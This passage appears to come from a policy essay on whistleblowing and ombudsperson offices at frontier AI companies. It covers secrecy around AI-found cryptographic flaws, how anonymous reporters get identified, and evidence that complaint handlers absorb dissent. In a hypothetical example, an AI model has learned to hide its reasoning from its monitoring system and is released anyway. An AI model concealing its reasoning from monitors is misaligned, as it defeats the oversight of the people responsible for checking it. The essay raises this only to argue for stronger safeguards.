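Some findings are too sensitive even for these arrangements. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

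Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on a new signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The December findings do, although the companies say the public faces no immediate threat. Redaction works when only a few paragraphs of a report are dangerous, but here even the name of an algorithm would tell attackers where to look.

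The public still got a useful warning. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

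Network operators could act on this without knowing the mathematics, because the agencies told them what to do and two governments vouched for the finding. An ombudsperson who has to warn people in general terms should also say what needs to happen, such as repeating a test before release, although the warning would carry less weight than one from two governments.

A cryptographer at one of the companies might worry that too many colleagues could open the file on the discovery. An investigator could check the access list without reading any mathematics. But if her concern was that the company had understated the weakness to the government, someone would have to read the work itself, and a private ombudsperson's office might not be allowed to.

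The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work and wants to see significant findings first, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Intelligence officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. If so, a foreign employee who raised a concern about her own discovery might not be allowed to read the reply.

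An office handling these cases would need reviewers who already had clearances, because vetting can take months. But the government can withdraw a clearance, which gives it leverage over the reviewer. The NSA also has its own interest in the subject, since breaking codes is part of its job. An employee who feared that the agency would keep a weakness secret to exploit it would need to tell someone outside the NSA with the necessary clearance.

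US intelligence agency staff can report concerns involving classified information to people who can lawfully see it. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If it doesn't, the employee may contact the committees directly after giving notice and following security instructions. Most AI company staff don't work for an intelligence agency, so they would need a similar law.

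The system can fail when an official in the chain refuses to pass on a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. A version for AI staff should send each complaint to the inspector general and a cleared congressional committee at the same time, so that no single official can hold it back.

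### When two details identify one person

Suppose 12 people opened a file about a failed test, and three people attended a meeting where managers decided to ignore the failure. An employee sends the office an anonymous report that mentions both the file and the meeting. The company can compare the file's access log with the meeting invitation in minutes. If only one of the three people at the meeting had opened the file, the company knows who wrote the report.

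This can easily happen by chance. In a hypothetical team of 60, 11 people besides the reporting employee opened the file and two besides her attended the meeting. If opening the file had nothing to do with attending the meeting, the chance that neither of those two had opened it is 48/59 × 47/58, or about 66%, and she would then be the only person who did both. In practice, people usually read a file before a meeting about it, which makes it less likely that she is the only one. But at most three people, including her, could have done both, and her manager may remember which of them objected.

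The report could leave out one of the two details. If it mentions only the file, there are 12 possible authors, but the office can't ask about the decision to ignore the test, which may be the more serious problem. Putting the two details in separate letters doesn't help if both letters reach the same manager.

The office would do better to obtain the facts again from another source. It could ask the company for every failed test and every launch decision from the past three releases, then cite the file and the meeting minutes it receives as its own findings. NRC inspectors do something similar when they check a suspect valve during a routine inspection. These requests would have to be routine, like the industry-wide office's monthly questions.

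The office should also avoid forwarding anything the employee sends. A company can give each reader a slightly different version of a document, so even one quoted sentence may identify the source. The office should tell her not to reopen the file to check a detail, because that would add her name to the file's access log again at a suspicious time.

Before contacting the company, the office should ask the employee how many people know each fact in her message and work out how many know all of them. If fewer than, say, ten people could have written the message, the office could refuse to send it unless she accepts the risk of being identified. She might accept if the danger is serious and the launch is close, but she should know the number before she decides.

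Tighter security makes anonymity harder. Restricting a dangerous file to five people reduces the chance of a leak, but it also means that any complaint about the file comes from one of those five, so the office can't promise anonymity. The employee would be better off with a written agreement, made before any dispute, that the company won't dismiss anyone for taking a concern to the office. The office could then track changes to all five people's jobs and pay.

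### Secrecy as a pretext

Companies can also use secrecy rules to avoid scrutiny or punish critics. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that trade secrecy is a central obstacle to holding companies accountable for their algorithms. She writes that courts have too often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

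Congress created the trade-secret immunity with this kind of misuse in mind. According to the law firm Troutman, the purpose was to ensure that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for theft. A court first granted the immunity in 2018, in a case where a dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination. The company countersued, alleging among other things that she had disclosed trade secrets to her own lawyer, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. The court found that the immunity covered this disclosure, but she had to defend herself against the claim in court to get that ruling.

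Cases are hard when the information really is sensitive and the company also has a reason to silence the employee. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers may be one, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages.

An ombudsperson's office with access to company records could check how the company treated other employees who disclosed confidential information. If managers ignored leaks of flattering product news but dismissed someone who shared a worrying test result with an outside expert, the secrecy rule probably wasn't the real reason for the dismissal. The office could also check when the company first marked the document as restricted, since a label added the day after a complaint would be suspicious.

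A company that wants to withhold evidence from the office should have to say what kind of secret it contains, what harm disclosure would do, and who else has seen it. A reviewer allowed to see the material should then check the company's answers. Embarrassment would not count as a harm. The letter's signatories made a similar distinction when they asked for open criticism with protection for trade secrets, but not for everything a company prefers to keep private.

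When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it gave the company no specific details of its national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). An ombudsperson could not overrule such an order, but one with a security-cleared reviewer could ask whether the restriction covered more people than necessary.

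California officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share a report of a critical safety incident with legislators, the governor or other agencies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They can still share the report after weighing those risks, so a company can't block it just by calling something a trade secret.

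Restrictions should also expire. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, so a secret about what a model can do may lose much of its value within months. Instructions for making a weapon, however, stay dangerous for far longer. The office could review each restriction every 90 days and ask the company to justify keeping it.

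## Whether such offices surface dissent or absorb it

An office for employees' concerns can make those concerns easier to ignore. Suppose a researcher tells her company's ombudsperson that a model due out in six weeks has learned to hide its reasoning from the monitoring system. The ombudsperson takes her seriously. After learning that she and her manager have quarrelled about monitoring before, the ombudsperson offers to mediate, and the manager apologises for leaving her out of meetings. The ombudsperson also passes the technical question to the head of monitoring, who approved the release and still sees no problem with it. Nobody writes any of this down, and the model comes out on time. The company can still tell journalists that staff can take safety concerns to an independent ombudsperson.

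Everyone in this story behaved decently, and the researcher may feel better treated than before. But her warning never reached anyone both able and willing to act on it. Without the office, she might have written to the directors or a regulator in the first week. This kind of containment is the most serious objection to having an ombudsperson.

It is hard to design an ombudsperson's office that doesn't absorb dissent, because the features that make it attractive can also have that effect. An office that keeps no records protects a researcher from a curious manager, but it also leaves her with no proof that she gave a warning. Mediation can repair her relationship with her manager without changing anything about the model. An impartial ombudsperson won't argue her case, and a kind and skilful one may make her more willing to wait.

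### How complaint handlers recast discrimination claims

Some of the most detailed evidence that internal complaint handling can absorb dissent comes from research on discrimination complaints. For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled such complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest. In the published version, *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), they concluded that complaint handlers tend to "recast discrimination claims as typical managerial problems".

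In one case, an employee complained of sexual harassment. The handler decided that the accused man belittled everyone, not just women, and brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. In another, a disabled employee had not received a requested workplace adjustment in time. The handler blamed managers for assigning work badly to everyone. The handlers thought most complaints pointed to a real problem, but usually one of poor management or clashing personalities. They may often have been right, but the researchers had no independent way to check.

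The handlers also talked about mediation as a kind of therapy. One described a first session in which people "dump the load". Another looked for material to convince an employee that age had nothing to do with a lost promotion. When the employee wasn't fully convinced, the handler brought in the supervisor and tried to improve the rapport between the two. Mediation like this can leave someone calmer without settling whether the complaint was justified.

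When handlers blamed a personality clash, they often moved the employee to another part of the company. This could be a sensible way to end a quarrel, but at an AI company it could also take a safety researcher away from the only model she was worried about.

Eight of the ten employers kept complaints confidential. One had fired a man for sexual harassment and told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there. This protected his privacy, but the next person with a similar complaint couldn't learn from the case. Similarly, if a company quietly repairs a faulty safety test after a complaint, other companies may go on using the same test.

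Nine of the ten handlers said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure. Edelman and her co-authors warned that, however well it worked, the procedure could also make an employer look fair and might count as evidence in its favour in court.

The internal route also had advantages. Six handlers said they usually finished a case within two weeks, far faster than a court. They could help people whose complaints would have failed in court, and many concerns about AI would fail there. Two handlers said that, if anything, they put the burden of proof on the employer.

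The study is small and more than 30 years old. The researchers didn't choose the employers at random, and they interviewed handlers, not the people who had complained. It shows convincingly how a claim can change as it passes through an office, but not how often this happens. At an AI company, the most likely change would be to recast a warning of danger as a difference of scientific opinion. That description is harder to challenge than "personality clash", because researchers do disagree about what a worrying result means.

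### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried something close to an ombudsperson. After serious failures of care at one hospital trust, inquiries led by the lawyer Robert Francis found that staff had kept quiet because they feared the consequences and thought speaking up was futile, as *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* recounts. From October 2016, every NHS trust (a local body that runs hospitals or other services) had to have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who listens to staff in confidence and presses for a response.

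Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'*, interviewed 87 guardians by phone. They then spent three months in each of six trusts, doing 109 more interviews and observing about 240 hours of meetings and other work. Trusts could decide how to set up the role, and most chose to spend very little on it. Some guardians did the role full time, while others fitted it around another job. Many said they had too little time to respond properly to concerns or to look for patterns in them. One guardian said there was "just no time to think", according to *Freedom to Speak Up Guardians need more support study finds*, a summary by the study's funder, NIHR.

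A trust can therefore delay concerns unintentionally by sending one person more of them than that person can handle. The role worked better where senior people were curious, looked for problems, and compared the guardian's information with other evidence. But Jones and colleagues thought guardians' jobs differed too much for a simple comparison of their effectiveness to mean much. They also cautioned that people who liked the scheme may have been more willing to take part.

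The more recent numbers come from the final report of the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported guardians across the country. The *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) counts 18,113 cases between April and September 2025. About 42% involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour, and 17% involved patient safety or the quality of care. (A case can fall into more than one category.) One guardian had told the researchers that patient safety concerns came up less often than they should.

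This pattern could mean that safety problems were turning into personal ones, but the figures don't prove it. Hospitals have other ways to report clinical incidents, so staff may go to guardians mainly with problems those systems handle badly. The categories also don't record how the worker first described the problem.

The office asked workers whether they would speak up again, and 74% of those who gave feedback said yes. But only 5,304 people responded, compared with more than 18,000 cases. Workers can also be glad they spoke up even if nothing changed.

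The NHS staff survey gives a better idea of whether people expect action. In 2025, 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 62% and 48%. The National Guardian's Office called this the "action gap" and warned that encouraging people to speak up without responding can leave them disillusioned. The survey covers all staff, most of whom have probably never used a guardian, so it can't show that guardians caused the gap. It does suggest that many staff who feel safe speaking up doubt that it will achieve anything.

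The national office closed on 30 June 2026, after a government-commissioned review recommended moving its work elsewhere. Guardians remain, but their trusts have more responsibility for the system. Under NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, trusts rather than guardians now submit the figures on concerns. NHS England, which oversees the health service, collects these figures and supports guardians. The public register of guardians has closed, and the national office's separate reviews of how well speaking up worked have ended. Many of the people consulted thought those reviews had not had their intended effect.

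The Health Service Journal (2026) reported in April that experts had warned the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England says it will keep the people who advise guardians suitably separate from its own work on whistleblowers' reports. The old office wasn't fully independent either. NHS England and the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, jointly funded it, and it was legally part of the commission, according to the consultancy James and West. It could still criticise the system publicly. The government was able to close it while keeping the guardians in place.

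### Companies with busier hotlines

The strongest evidence for internal reporting comes from Stubben and Welch (2020), *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US-listed companies, using data from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's hotline. Companies whose systems received more reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower.

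The two researchers summarised an earlier version of their study, based on more than 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one. Over the next three years, the heavier user had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. In the first year, the differences were 3.9% and 8.9%.

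Stubben and Welch think reports help managers find problems before they become expensive. If they are right, a large number of reports is a sign that a company listens to its staff. A low number may mean very little, because a company can keep reports down by never telling staff that the hotline exists. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed to receive no reports (NAVEX Global, 2018).

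The study couldn't establish cause and effect. Well-run companies may both promote their hotlines and treat people better, which would reduce lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. In the study's earlier version, companies with weaker governance were indeed less likely to use their systems actively.

Fewer lawsuits could also mean that hotlines contain complaints rather than resolve them. If hotline staff persuade employees that their complaints are really misunderstandings, fewer will sue, and those who do may settle for less. The researchers found no link between hotlines and reports to regulators, which is modest evidence against this explanation, because a hotline that mainly kept complaints away from regulators should reduce those reports. The fall in government fines also fits better with companies fixing problems, although regulators can't fine a company for something they never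 hear about.

This research provides little evidence about dangerous AI models. About 55% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied concerned human resources, such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. The researchers couldn't read the reports, so they couldn't check whether a particular danger had gone away. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the risks that worry AI staff, because a company could suppress every warning about a lawful but catastrophic risk and still have an excellent legal record until something went wrong.

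The three bodies of evidence also come from workplaces where the same problems recur. Hospitals and large companies deal with harassment every year, and someone who handles a case badly may get another chance. A frontier AI company might receive one grave warning in several years. Its staff also differ from most workers. Many could find another job quickly, which gives them some bargaining power, but unvested shares and visas reduce it. It would be unwise to apply a percentage from any of these studies to an AI company. The studies are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong and what to measure.

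### Who has leverage over the office

Containment is more likely if the office depends on people who would prefer not to hear the concern. Those people can capture an office without giving any improper instruction, because its staff may simply learn which questions cause trouble. Four kinds of dependence matter most:

| Host | Who pays | Who appoints and dismisses | Who controls the evidence | Where staff may go next |
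|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The company | Executives or directors | The company | Another job there or at a rival |
| Industry-funded body | Member companies | A board, which members may help to choose | Each member, under its contract | A member company |
| Philanthropy-funded body | Often a few donors | Trustees | Each company, with no duty to share it | AI companies, evaluators or campaign groups |
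| Safety institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or senior officials | Each company, by voluntary agreement | AI companies or other public bodies |

An ombudsperson inside a company depends on it in all four ways. Edelman and colleagues noted that complaint handlers' careers were tied to the employer, and the same would be true of an ombudsperson who hoped for promotion. Executives would lose some of their leverage if the directors appointed the ombudsperson for a fixed term. A single term of, say, six years would be better than a renewable one, because the ombudsperson would not spend the last year trying to win reappointment. The company could also agree never to give the ombudsperson another job. Even with these rules, the company would still control the evidence.

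The independence of an industry-funded office depends heavily on how its members split the bill. If six companies pay equal shares, the departure of one costs the office 17% of its income, which it could probably survive. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the largest might provide half the budget, and its threat to leave would be very hard to ignore. Equal shares and a reserve worth two years' spending would reduce this risk. The members should also hold only a minority of board seats, as the employers do on Hanford's council.

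Member companies also have common interests, and no rule about shares of the budget can change that. As the office's funders, they would least want it to publish a finding that several of them were taking the same shortcut, because that could lead to regulation of them all. The office's founding agreement should therefore give it the right to publish findings about the whole industry without its members' approval.

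An office funded by donations would be less likely to be captured by AI companies than one they pay for, but donors could bring other pressures. A donor might own shares in an AI company, or might want AI development to stop and so prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. An office that exaggerated concerns to please such a donor would give companies a good reason to refuse it access. To reduce these risks, the office could publish its donors' names and AI shareholdings and limit each donor to perhaps a quarter of its budget. A company in a dispute could still decline to answer its questions, and companies could ignore it more easily than an office they fund.

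A safety institute depends on the companies for access to their models, though not for money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how outside evaluators could escalate a serious finding, first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the company didn't resolve it, and in exceptional cases to the government. The paper acknowledges that escalation outside the company may be hard to arrange while access is voluntary. It also recommends protecting individual evaluators from retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. Without that protection, an institute's managers might discourage an official whose persistence could jeopardise access to the next model.

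Governments can also pressure their own offices. Edelman and colleagues cite a case in which a state agency fired mediators for telling people about their legal rights. The closure of the National Guardian's Office shows how easily a government can remove an independent voice. An institute's ombudsperson would be safer with a term of office and a budget set by law.

Staff often move between institutes, evaluators and companies. Before OpenAI dismissed them, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, according to Korbak and colleagues. Both went on to criticise OpenAI publicly, so joining a company does not guarantee loyalty to it. But an official who hopes to work for a company next year still has a reason not to annoy it. Barring officials for a year or two from joining any company involved in their cases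 would help, though it would make recruitment harder.

### Which safeguards work against containment

Supporters of an ombudsperson have four main replies to the objection. The office could publish counts and outcomes, set deadlines after which an employee may go elsewhere, give employees direct access to the board and a regulator, and remain optional. Each works better against some forms of containment than others:

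| Form of containment | Safeguard that helps most | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing replaces action | Published outcomes | The office counts a calmer employee as a solved problem |
| Delay | A deadline, then another recipient | The company refuses promptly |
| A safety problem becomes a personal one | The employee's own written account goes directly to the board | Directors also treat it as a quarrel |
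| The concern returns to the managers responsible | Direct access to the board and a regulator | The board approved the decision and no regulator has authority |
| No record remains | A dated receipt and published counts | The receipt identifies the employee |
| The company uses the office as proof of openness | Published outcomes and an independent staff survey | The numbers are too small to publish safely |

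Case counts alone are not enough to judge whether such an office is working. Cases brought to NHS guardians rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, partly because there were many more guardians. But in 2025, staff confidence in speaking up was at a five-year low.

An office should also publish what happened to the concerns it received. Ganz and Koch want authorities that receive whistleblowers' reports to publish how many cases they get, how these end and how long they take. An ombudsperson could usefully add how the employee first described the problem. Suppose an office received 12 concerns in a year, seven of them about safety. It could report that two of the seven led to a new test, one was refused with reasons, one was still open after 90 days, and three ended as workplace disputes. An outside reviewer could then read those three files and judge whether the office had turned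 a safety concern into a workplace dispute. The office would need to keep some records, with the employee's consent. Small companies might have to combine several years' figures to protect people's identities.

AI companies could also copy the two questions from the NHS survey, asking staff whether they feel safe raising a concern and whether they expect the company to act on it. An outside body should run the survey and publish the answers. If more staff felt safe raising concerns after an office opened, but few still expected the company to act, the office would probably be absorbing dissent. The survey would also include staff who had never used the office, without revealing anything about a particular concern.

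Deadlines work well against delay if the employee can take the concern elsewhere once they pass. Ganz and Koch say that without deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to assume nobody will act, and consider this the main deterrent to reporting. However, they don't recommend that US laws protect disclosures to the public, because the country has no precedent for it. Most American staff would therefore have to go to a government authority or Congress. The deadline should also require a reasoned answer, so that a last-minute dismissal doesn't satisfy it.

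Letting employees report directly to the board or outside bodies is the best safeguard against sending a concern back to the people who caused it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the internal channel, independently of executives and the legal team, and that employees ideally be able to use it to report directly to the board. Saunders goes further and proposes informing the board and outside bodies simultaneously. The escalation process in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lets the developer respond first. That is reasonable for an evaluator with months to work, but a concern can stop at each step, and an employee with a launch six weeks away needs the simultaneous reporting that Saunders proposes.

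Simultaneous reporting shouldn't apply to an employee's first conversation with the ombudsperson, or few people would risk having one. She should be able to talk privately and then decide whether to report. If she does, she should describe the danger in her own words, and the ombudsperson should forward her description unchanged unless a detail would identify her. The ombudsperson could handle any dispute with her manager separately. This would have helped the researcher in the opening example, because the directors would have read about a model that hides its reasoning, whatever happened in the mediation.

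The last safeguard, leaving employees free to bypass the office, protects them when the others fail. Some evidence suggests that people use this freedom sensibly. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the US government. Half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before they went to the regulator. They were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance, which were less likely to investigate reports and more likely to retaliate. Many of those who skipped internal reporting seem to have judged their employers correctly, and a duty to report internally would have harmed these whistleblowers most.

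Companies can point out that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so many may have had little merit. They might reasonably want a chance to correct a misunderstanding before a regulator gets involved. But these whistleblowers stood to earn a share of any money recovered, while an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would not. The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied also tended to turn to outside recipients over time, so requiring employees to report internally first might often just delay the outside report.

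The signatories of the right-to-warn letter accepted a duty to try an adequate process first, but only before going public, and any such rule should be limited to that case. Publishing confidential details about a model could do harm that a report to a regulator is much less likely to do, so it is fair to ask an employee to try a confidential route first. She should be able to go straight to a regulator or an independent body rather than having to start with an office her employer controls.
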